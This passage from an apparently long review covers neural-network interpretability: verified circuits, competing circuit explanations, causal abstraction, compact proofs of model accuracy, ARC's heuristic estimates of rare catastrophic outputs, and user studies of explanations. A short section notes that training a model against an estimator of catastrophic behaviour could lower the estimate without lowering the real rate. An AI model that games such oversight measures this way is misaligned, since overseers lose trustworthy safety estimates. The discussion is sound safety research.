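| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 |

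All the proved circuits were robust by construction, because the search removes a component only when the verifier has proved that the rest is robust. Most circuits found from samples failed the robustness check, although the proved ones were only slightly larger. On the digits, a proved circuit had on average 4.1 neurons that the corresponding sample circuit lacked, and the sample circuit had 0.8 that the proved one lacked. Sampling therefore found mostly the same neurons but missed several that the guarantee required.

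The comparison somewhat understates what sampling can do. The sampling method took about 0.3 seconds or less and used only the original images. Adding copies altered by an attack designed to fool the circuit might have closed part of the gap in a fraction of the verifier's time.

Depending on the network, 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits found with zeros passed the test of patching robustness, as did 33 to 63 per cent of those found with averages. These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31 per cent of cases on the photographs. A proved circuit for the photographs took 90 minutes to find and kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so it hardly simplified the network. On the digits, proved circuits also kept most of the network when the region of inputs was larger. They grew from about 16 of the 34 neurons to 29 when each pixel could change by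 0.05 instead of 0.01.

In the main tests on classifiers, the guarantees also cover only the score of the correct class. The tolerance for input robustness is 2 points on the digits and 5 on the traffic signs. A circuit could stay within the tolerance and still choose a different digit. When Hadad and colleagues required all ten digit scores to stay within 4 points, the average proved circuit had 28 neurons.

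The networks in these experiments had at most 72 components, and each proof covers only tiny changes to a few images. Much research on circuits concerns language models, which are far larger and contain attention layers that are difficult to verify. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve.

Even a proved circuit is only a list of components. Somebody still has to interpret what the components do, and Hadad and colleagues offered only a few illustrations of this. For one picture of a bird, the proved circuit included a filter that the sample circuit lacked. That filter responded strongly to the part of the picture where most of the disturbance was, and the other three filters in its layer did not. Hadad and colleagues suggested that the filter may have helped to stabilise the circuit, but they didn't claim to have shown this.

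### Many circuits in one network

The six-component network has five subset-minimal circuits: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. All five return the right answer for every input, so no proof of faithfulness can distinguish between them. Yet they suggest different explanations of what the network does, because one copies x₂ while the others mix x₁ into the calculation and then cancel it.

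Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that trained networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then listed every possible circuit. They ran each one on the validation data with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no mistakes.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read each unit in a perfect circuit as a logic gate. A unit can often be read in several ways. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, a and b, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat 0 as "false" and anything higher as "true", it computes "a or b". If we treat only 2 as "true", it computes "a and b". A reading must also fit the gates in the next layer, which rules out some combinations. Even so, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit,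 or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

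These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be milder in large language models. They reasonably add that someone would have to show why. Their test of a circuit is weaker than Hadad and colleagues' guarantees, so requiring robustness might eliminate many of the 85 circuits. But requiring agreement on every input can still leave several circuits, as it does in the six-component network.

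Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output can use any faithful circuit. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting its circuit has more reason to worry, because another circuit that produces the same behaviour may survive. A scientist who wants to know which algorithm the network actually uses has the most difficulty, because the evidence supports thousands of incompatible answers.

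### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when an algorithm correctly describes a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies it to the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. The algorithm must match the network's outputs and also predict what happens when somebody changes the network's internal values, because two different algorithms can have the same outputs.

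Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network, such as setting two units to chosen values. A map ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and a map τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The condition is

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. In other words, interfering with the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the interference and then running the algorithm.

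Geiger and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that takes four numbers, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then outputs yes if both checks have the same result. In their network, the units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) together represent the first check, because they are equal only when x₁ = x₂.

To test this, we first run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match and the answer is yes. We then run it on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair doesn't match and the two units have the values 1 and 0. Finally, we run it on (1, 1, 0, 0) again with those two values copied into the units. The equivalent step in the algorithm is to change the first check to "no match" and leave the second alone, which changes the answer to no. The network's answer also changes to no.

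In this example, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues call this a constructive abstraction. The general condition doesn't require such groups, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention even if no one knows where in the network each variable is.

In large networks, a variable is rarely confined to a few units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, so that some coordinates hold the variable. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

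### When the mapping can be anything

The result depends on how complicated the alignment map is allowed to be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, practically any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer can produce every output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers.

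The proof works because an unlimited map can carry out the algorithm itself. Every input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them and write the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map only has to output activations from which the rest of the network will produce the algorithm's answer. Such activations exist because the layer can produce every output. The bank's translation had the same defect, because it secretly ran the lending network.

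Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one experiment, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and it has to name the recipient. With a complex enough map, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent even on untrained language models with random weights. When the task was to compare two pairs, a complex map achieved over 80 per cent on a random network. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for one algorithm whichever map they used, even on a trained network. They suspect that the map was too small, so a perfect match may exist but be hard to find.

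The obvious solution is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use linear ones, on the hypothesis that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, which is how a meaningful measure should behave. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the maps further, to linear ones that can't lengthen vectors. But some networks appear to store some information in curved patterns, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They recommend linear maps to people who have reason to think the features they want are linear.

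Another reply is to test the mapping on new cases. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. In the experiment with names, a complex map did poorly on test sentences with names absent from its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training names. Testing on new names is therefore useful, but an ordinary held-out sample isn't enough, because the maps that succeeded on random networks also did well on new sentences with familiar names.

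Even a linear map can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb direction is −0.5 for both, since both words are singular. A map can define a new coordinate at 45 degrees to these two directions. Copying its value from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds 1 to both the neuron and the verb direction. The verb direction rises to +0.5, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". A researcher could conclude that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, although by construction it doesn't.

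They report finding similar false features in trained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Whether such features are a fault depends partly on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute about a related illusion, in which defenders of these methods replied that the interventions still predict and control what the model does. That is enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but not for a linguist who wants to know how it chooses its verbs.

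### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several explanations pass every test of faithfulness, *Evaluating Explanations* (Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, 2025) proposes choosing between them by the virtues philosophers of science use to compare theories, such as simplicity and precision. Suppose one account of the bank's network is that debt above a certain level hurts applicants, and another is that, for someone with no late payments who earns more than she owes, each thousand of debt above 30 thousand lowers her score by three points. Both are true, but the second is more precise because it would be easier to prove wrong.

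Some of this is easy to formalise. In Bayesian terms, the probability of an explanation E given the observed outputs D is

P(E | D) ∝ P(D | E) × P(E)

The factor P(D | E) is higher for explanations that predict the data more precisely. An explanation that gives each of ten refusals a probability of one half scores 1/1,024, while one that predicts all ten with certainty scores 1. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits all predict the observed outputs perfectly, so they all have the same P(D | E). The choice between them then depends on P(E), how plausible each explanation was beforehand, and any preference for simplicity would have to be included there.

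Simplicity is harder to define. Counting components would select {v₁} in the six-component network, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in theirs. They also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. If we count the steps of the algorithm instead, the count depends on the vocabulary. Exclusive-or is one step if the vocabulary includes it, but four if the vocabulary has only "and", "or" and "not", because it must be written as (a or b) and not (a and b). Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a clear definition of simplicity as future work.

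The framework is formal in places, but it has no formula for combining the virtues. Räz had the same difficulty weighing his four dimensions of interpretability against one another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, which establish how well a model performs in far fewer steps than checking every input would take. Both the length of such a proof and the accuracy it guarantees can be measured, but somebody still has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

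## Using an understanding of a network to shorten proofs about it

The guarantees for circuits, like proofs of local robustness, cover small changes to a few chosen inputs. A computer could prove that a network is right on most of its possible inputs by running it on every one of them. This requires no understanding of the network, but it takes far too long for almost any network people use. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an understanding of the network to shorten the proof. They also judge an explanation of the network by how short a proof it yields and how tightly that proof bounds the network's accuracy.

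### Length, tightness and the worst case

Their theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

M is the network, t is an input, l is the right answer, f scores the network's output, and E is the average over a stated distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues make every input equally likely and set f to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads the network's weights and calculates the bound b. The argument shows that, whatever the weights are, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. Since the argument is short and people write it only once, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The bound's tightness is b divided by the true accuracy. A program that always returns zero gives a valid proof with no computation,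 but the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. A program that runs the network on every input gives a perfectly tight bound and the longest proof.

An explanation lets the program skip some of this work, but it never accounts for everything in the network. Gross and colleagues replace the unexplained parts with the values that would most harm the network's performance, a method they call pessimal ablation.

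Suppose somebody understands h₁ in the bank's network but knows only that h₂ lies between 0 and 25. The score is h₁ − 2h₂ − 20, so it could be as low as h₁ − 70. For an applicant who ought to get a loan, they can prove the network's decision right only if h₁ is at least 70. Somebody who also knows that h₂ is zero whenever debt plus ten per late payment is at most 30 can prove many more decisions right, because h₁ only has to reach 20 for those applicants.

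### How a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each starting from different random weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. On average they are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

The attention layer divides its attention among the four numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times the share that a number one smaller would get. The layer then copies, raising each number's output score in proportion to its share. For the sequence 5, 62, 10, 63, the 63 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and the 62 gets almost all the rest, so the network answers 63.

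The margin can be much narrower. If the sequence is 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 62s share the rest. The network should still answer 63, but a fairly small disturbance could change its answer.

Several effects could disturb the network's computation. A number's position in the sequence slightly affects its share, and the last number has a small direct effect on the output because the network reads its answer from that position. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

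### Removing cases

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

The first shortcut uses the structure of the attention layer. Suppose the sequence is 10, 40, 63, 25. The 10 and the 40 both draw attention away from the 63, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one would alone. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 10, 10, 63, 25 and 40, 40, 63, 25, then it is right on the original sequence. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144, and vary the number of copies of the third.

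It also assumes the worst order of the earlier numbers instead of checking every order. Position typically changes a number's share by about a third, which would be enough to reverse the answer for three 62s and a 63. If the network fails on one order, the program counts all of them as failures. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 0.953.

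Their sub-cubic proofs do not go through combinations of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the program groups them and assumes that each affects the output as badly as the worst one would. It also separates effects that the cubic proof adds up case by case. For example, it finds the most harmful direct effect any last number could have, then assumes that effect in every case. The number of operations falls to about 2²¹ (2 million), and the guarantee falls to 0.702.

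Even this bound depends on an algebraic refinement. Suppose one effect on a score is +5 when the largest number is even and −5 when it is odd, while another is −5 when it is even and +5 when it is odd, give or take 1. Together they never lower the score by more than 1, but if the program takes the worst case of each separately, it gets −5 − 6 = −11. The refinement moves the second effect's average in each case into the first effect before looking for the worst case, so the fives cancel and the result is −1. Without this refinement, the guaranteed accuracy would be 0.349.

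| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the refinement | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified to one pattern | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |

Shorter proofs save more computation as the sequence gets longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

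But Gross and colleagues also estimated the true accuracy of these networks by sampling, and got 99.5 per cent. For someone who only wants to know how often a network is right, sampling gives a better figure, with a small and known risk of error. The proof removes that risk but gives a much lower figure. They present compact proofs mainly as a measure of how well people understand a network, and their results support that use better than they support certifying networks.

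### Whether shorter proofs need more understanding

The last column of the table is their measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. With no explanation, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof replaces this list with three 64-by-64 tables, for attention, copying and the direct effect, and two small tables for position. Together these tables hold 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

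Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic, and found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call the correlation only suggestive, and the table includes an exception. The number of operations and the number of unexplained dimensions both fall from the first row to the third, but the proof in the last row takes slightly more operations than the other sub-cubic proofs and leaves fewer dimensions unexplained.

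Comparing networks under the same type of proof also supports the claim that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work. One sub-cubic proof replaces the attention table with a single pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. Across the 151 networks, the proof tends to give tighter bounds where this pattern fits better. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds.

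The part of the proof that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten also seems to be a part they didn't fully understand. They knew that the network copies numbers, but not how its weights produce a 64-by-64 copying table from vectors of only 32 numbers, so the program had to calculate the whole table. However, failing to find a short proof doesn't show that none exists, and someone might use an algebraic trick to shorten a proof without learning anything about the network. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

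### How small errors add up

The attention table is the product of several weight matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern, with a small error, and so is the product. Gross and colleagues therefore tried to simplify each matrix separately, which would have shortened the proof further. The resulting bound on accuracy was vacuous, because the proof had to cover the worst way the errors could combine. The bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

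The same thing happens in simple addition. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 1. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors partly cancel, and in a trained network there may be no short way to show this. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is often the case and call the problem compounding structureless noise. Calculating the product in full would avoid the problem, but the proof would then no longer be shorter.

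Errors that grow from layer to layer are a more serious obstacle for the method than slow computers. Larger networks have more layers, so an explanation that is nearly right about every part might still give no guarantee about the whole network.

### Choosing between rival explanations

Two groups of researchers had given apparently incompatible accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to assess both accounts and their own. In their main experiment, a network receives two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

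In their account, the network represents a rearrangement by its effect on a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points that trade places. If a network did this perfectly, the right answer would beat the others by the same margin for every pair. The verification program therefore builds an idealised network and runs it on one pair to find that margin. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the margin is 10 and the scores differ by at most 4 for some pair, the real network must be right about that pair. If they could differ by 12, the program counts the pair as a mistake.

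Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in this half departed from their account, for example by lacking some of the units the account requires. Among the 55 networks that did not depart from it, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

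According to one of the earlier accounts, each unit responds identically to whole families of rearrangements, called cosets. A proof based on this account gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks. The account describes individual units correctly but leaves much about how they work together unspecified, so the proof had to assume the worst case for the rest. Wu and colleagues also had to turn the informal explanation into a proof themselves, and may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore don't conclude that the account is false.

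A tight bound is therefore good evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found that experiments interfering with a network's units can refute an explanation but don't confirm it as strongly. They took the experiments that had seemed to support the coset account and repeated them on a network for which it couldn't be true, and the results again seemed to support it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute as a reason to look for standards that could settle such cases. Even a tight bound can't rule out every rival explanation, though, since two different explanations might both lead to short proofs.

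### Addition on a clock

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a layer of hidden units like h₁ and h₂, which the networks for finding the largest number don't have. Their networks add two numbers from 0 to 58 and start again from zero after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out this layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer itself as a black box.

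Yip and colleagues found that its 512 units approximate an area under a curve. For two inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and k is one of a few frequencies the trained network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to an estimate of the integral.

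This explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running the layer on any pair of inputs. The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so the error of each strip can be bounded using only its width and placement, which a program can read from the weights. In the network studied most closely, the bound was between 48 and 70 per cent of the typical size of the area, depending on the frequency. The actual errors were between 3 and 5 per cent.

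They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. Where the approximation worked well in these networks, the median bound was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive method. These bounds cover only one layer's error, so they don't guarantee that a network's answers are right. They are also far above the actual errors, even though the explanation seems to be correct. Yip and colleagues attribute this difference to gaps and overlaps between strips, which partly cancel in ways they don't know how to calculate efficiently.

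### Generating the proofs automatically

In all these studies, people had to work out an explanation and write a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activations in many layers of the original network as combinations of a few features from a shared list. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any network that has a crosscoder.

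The recipe follows the error from layer to layer. If ε is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

K × ε + the new error in that layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers. With current crosscoders, the recipe gives a vacuous bound for a whole model, though not for a single layer of hidden units.

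Part of the new error arises because features interact. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −2 to a unit that replaces negative sums with zero. Together they produce an output of 1, but adding their separate outputs gives 3 + 0 = 3. To avoid checking every combination of features, the recipe keeps only the strongest feature at each unit and treats the others as error.

The researchers turned this error into a penalty for training better crosscoders and tested it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the total contribution to a unit from 30 to 80 per cent, but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20 per cent less accurate. In the middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a milder penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance when it could use only the strongest feature at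 each unit, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The attempt to write a proof produced a useful measure of how features interact, but no guarantee about the model.

### Replacing proof with a reasoned estimate

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid compounding errors by replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, mainly studies such estimates. The approach goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. They call the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument. Its basic rule is to treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

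Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which independence helps. Suppose an AI system's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, since a smaller sample would probably contain no catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million inputs.

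In this example, somebody has studied the system and found that the conditions are independent. Under the presumption of independence, researchers would make the same estimate if they merely knew of no connection between them. Without further information, a proof could establish only that the probability is between zero and one in a million. If the conditions always occurred together, the heuristic estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A new fact about the network can therefore overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof.

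The center wants its estimates to come from a network's structure rather than its behaviour on a sample, and calls such estimates mechanistic. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Someone relying on sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would count those hundred inputs as 1 but keep the average over the rest at zero, because nothing in the argument connects them to the hundred. The estimate should rise to 1 only when someone gives a structural reason why the network always returns 1.

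Researchers at the center conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, which they call the matching sampling principle. If G is the estimate and M(x) is the network's output, the aim is

(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error that an average over that many random inputs would typically have. To achieve this, the estimating program may use an explanation about as long as the network itself.

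The Alignment Research Center's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. To address this, the center requires good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

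It would also be an unusual kind of interpretability, because no person would have to understand the explanation. The center expects that explanations of real networks may be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and usable only by a program.

### Estimates for random networks

The center's most detailed result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives a method for estimating a multilayer perceptron's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. The network's weights are random, as they are before training.

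For one hidden unit, the calculation is simple. If the sum z going into the unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is

E[max(0, z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

With many units, the program also has to track how their outputs vary together. It does this with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The program calculates cumulants one layer at a time up to a chosen order and mostly ignores higher ones. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

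Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial, but they expect it to extend to other kinds. In experiments on networks with ordinary units, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations.

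The new method had an even greater advantage with rare events. A sample of N inputs is nearly useless for estimating probabilities far below 1/N. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar number of operations, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

These gains are in the number of operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't adapted it to the hardware. They have since announced a contest with AIcrowd to improve on their algorithms for random networks.

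### What the estimates give up

The networks in these experiments had about 330,000 weights, roughly 40 times as many as Gross and colleagues' networks for finding the largest of four numbers, and an unlimited number of possible inputs. But this comparison makes the estimates look better than they should, because Gross and colleagues' networks had been trained and these had not. Training creates connections between units, which can make the higher-order cumulants that the program ignores important. The Alignment Research Center thinks the program would need advice about which cumulants to track, updated at every step of training. The center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder.

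Wu and colleagues' theorem also bounds the error only on average over random weights. For any particular network, the estimate has neither a guarantee nor the margin of error that a random sample provides.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small. This training would reinforce any change to the weights that lowered the estimate, even if the actual rate stayed the same. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate when a model is trained against it, and nobody has yet built one for trained networks. A compact proof doesn't have this weakness, because its argument holds for any weights. Training could make the bound vacuous, but it could never push the guaranteed accuracy above the true accuracy.

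## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A loan officer or a refused applicant, unlike a program, has to understand an explanation and act on it. An explanation helps them only if they act better with it than without it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test this with people, as did Hanna Wallach, who helped run two of the most detailed studies.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

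Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argued that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and can only vary how they present a model and measure what people then do. The team asked members of the public to estimate the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight features of each, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Four groups also saw a model's predictions, which were the same across groups for every apartment but one. Two of these groups had a model that used all eight features, and two had one that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Within each pair, only one group could see the model's weights. A fifth group worked without a model.

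After practising on ten apartments, the people with a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Participants who could see the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. This version was the most simulatable in Lipton's terms and came closest to meeting Barbiero and colleagues' original definition. But on the ten ordinary apartments, these participants followed the model no more closely than those given the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have done well to follow it, because on average the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

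The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the weights had the information needed to spot this mistake, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people with a black box. The other apartment, from a real sale, had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights again made worse estimates than people with a black box, and people with no model made the best estimates.

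Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did visible weights make the large mistakes harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they heard of the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

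The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and then revises the estimate to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-feature model as for the hidden eight-feature one. Telling people that the black box's predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

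People may have missed the mistakes because the numbers on the screen distracted them from the unusual number of bathrooms. They may also have anchored, meaning that they stayed too close to a number they already had in mind. People who could see the weights had often just worked out the model's inflated price for themselves. In the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but seeing the weights still made it harder for people to correct the mistakes, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

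The warning in the fourth experiment was a line of red text that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. It improved people's estimates, and the gap between people who saw the weights and people who didn't was no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that people had too much to look at but doesn't prove it, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested for the gap separately with and without the warning. For a 350-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights still tended to stay closer to the prediction even with the warning, though this could easily be chance.

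These results come from members of the public who used one linear model briefly and were paid the same however accurate they were. A loan officer who works with the same model every day might learn which cases it gets wrong. The experiment's design is also a good argument for visible weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's weights and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. Visible weights helped people who studied the model in advance, much as a readable model had exposed the asthma rule, even though they hindered people judging one apartment at a time. The paper suggests warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first and showing the weights only on request.

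### Data scientists and their tools

Data scientists study models in advance as part of their job, but the tools for it don't always work as intended. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about the problems they commonly meet. They then built these problems into census data and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each examined a model with one of two tools. One plots the curves of a generalised additive model, and the other computes SHAP scores, here for an ensemble of decision trees.

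Kaur and colleagues had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as software sometimes does when a value is missing. The models therefore learned that being exactly 38 makes a high income much more likely. Only four of the eleven participants questioned this. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one person noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three different names. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

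Everyone in this study had a tool, so it doesn't show how many problems they would have found without one. It does show that people can explain away a fault even when a plot makes it visible. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

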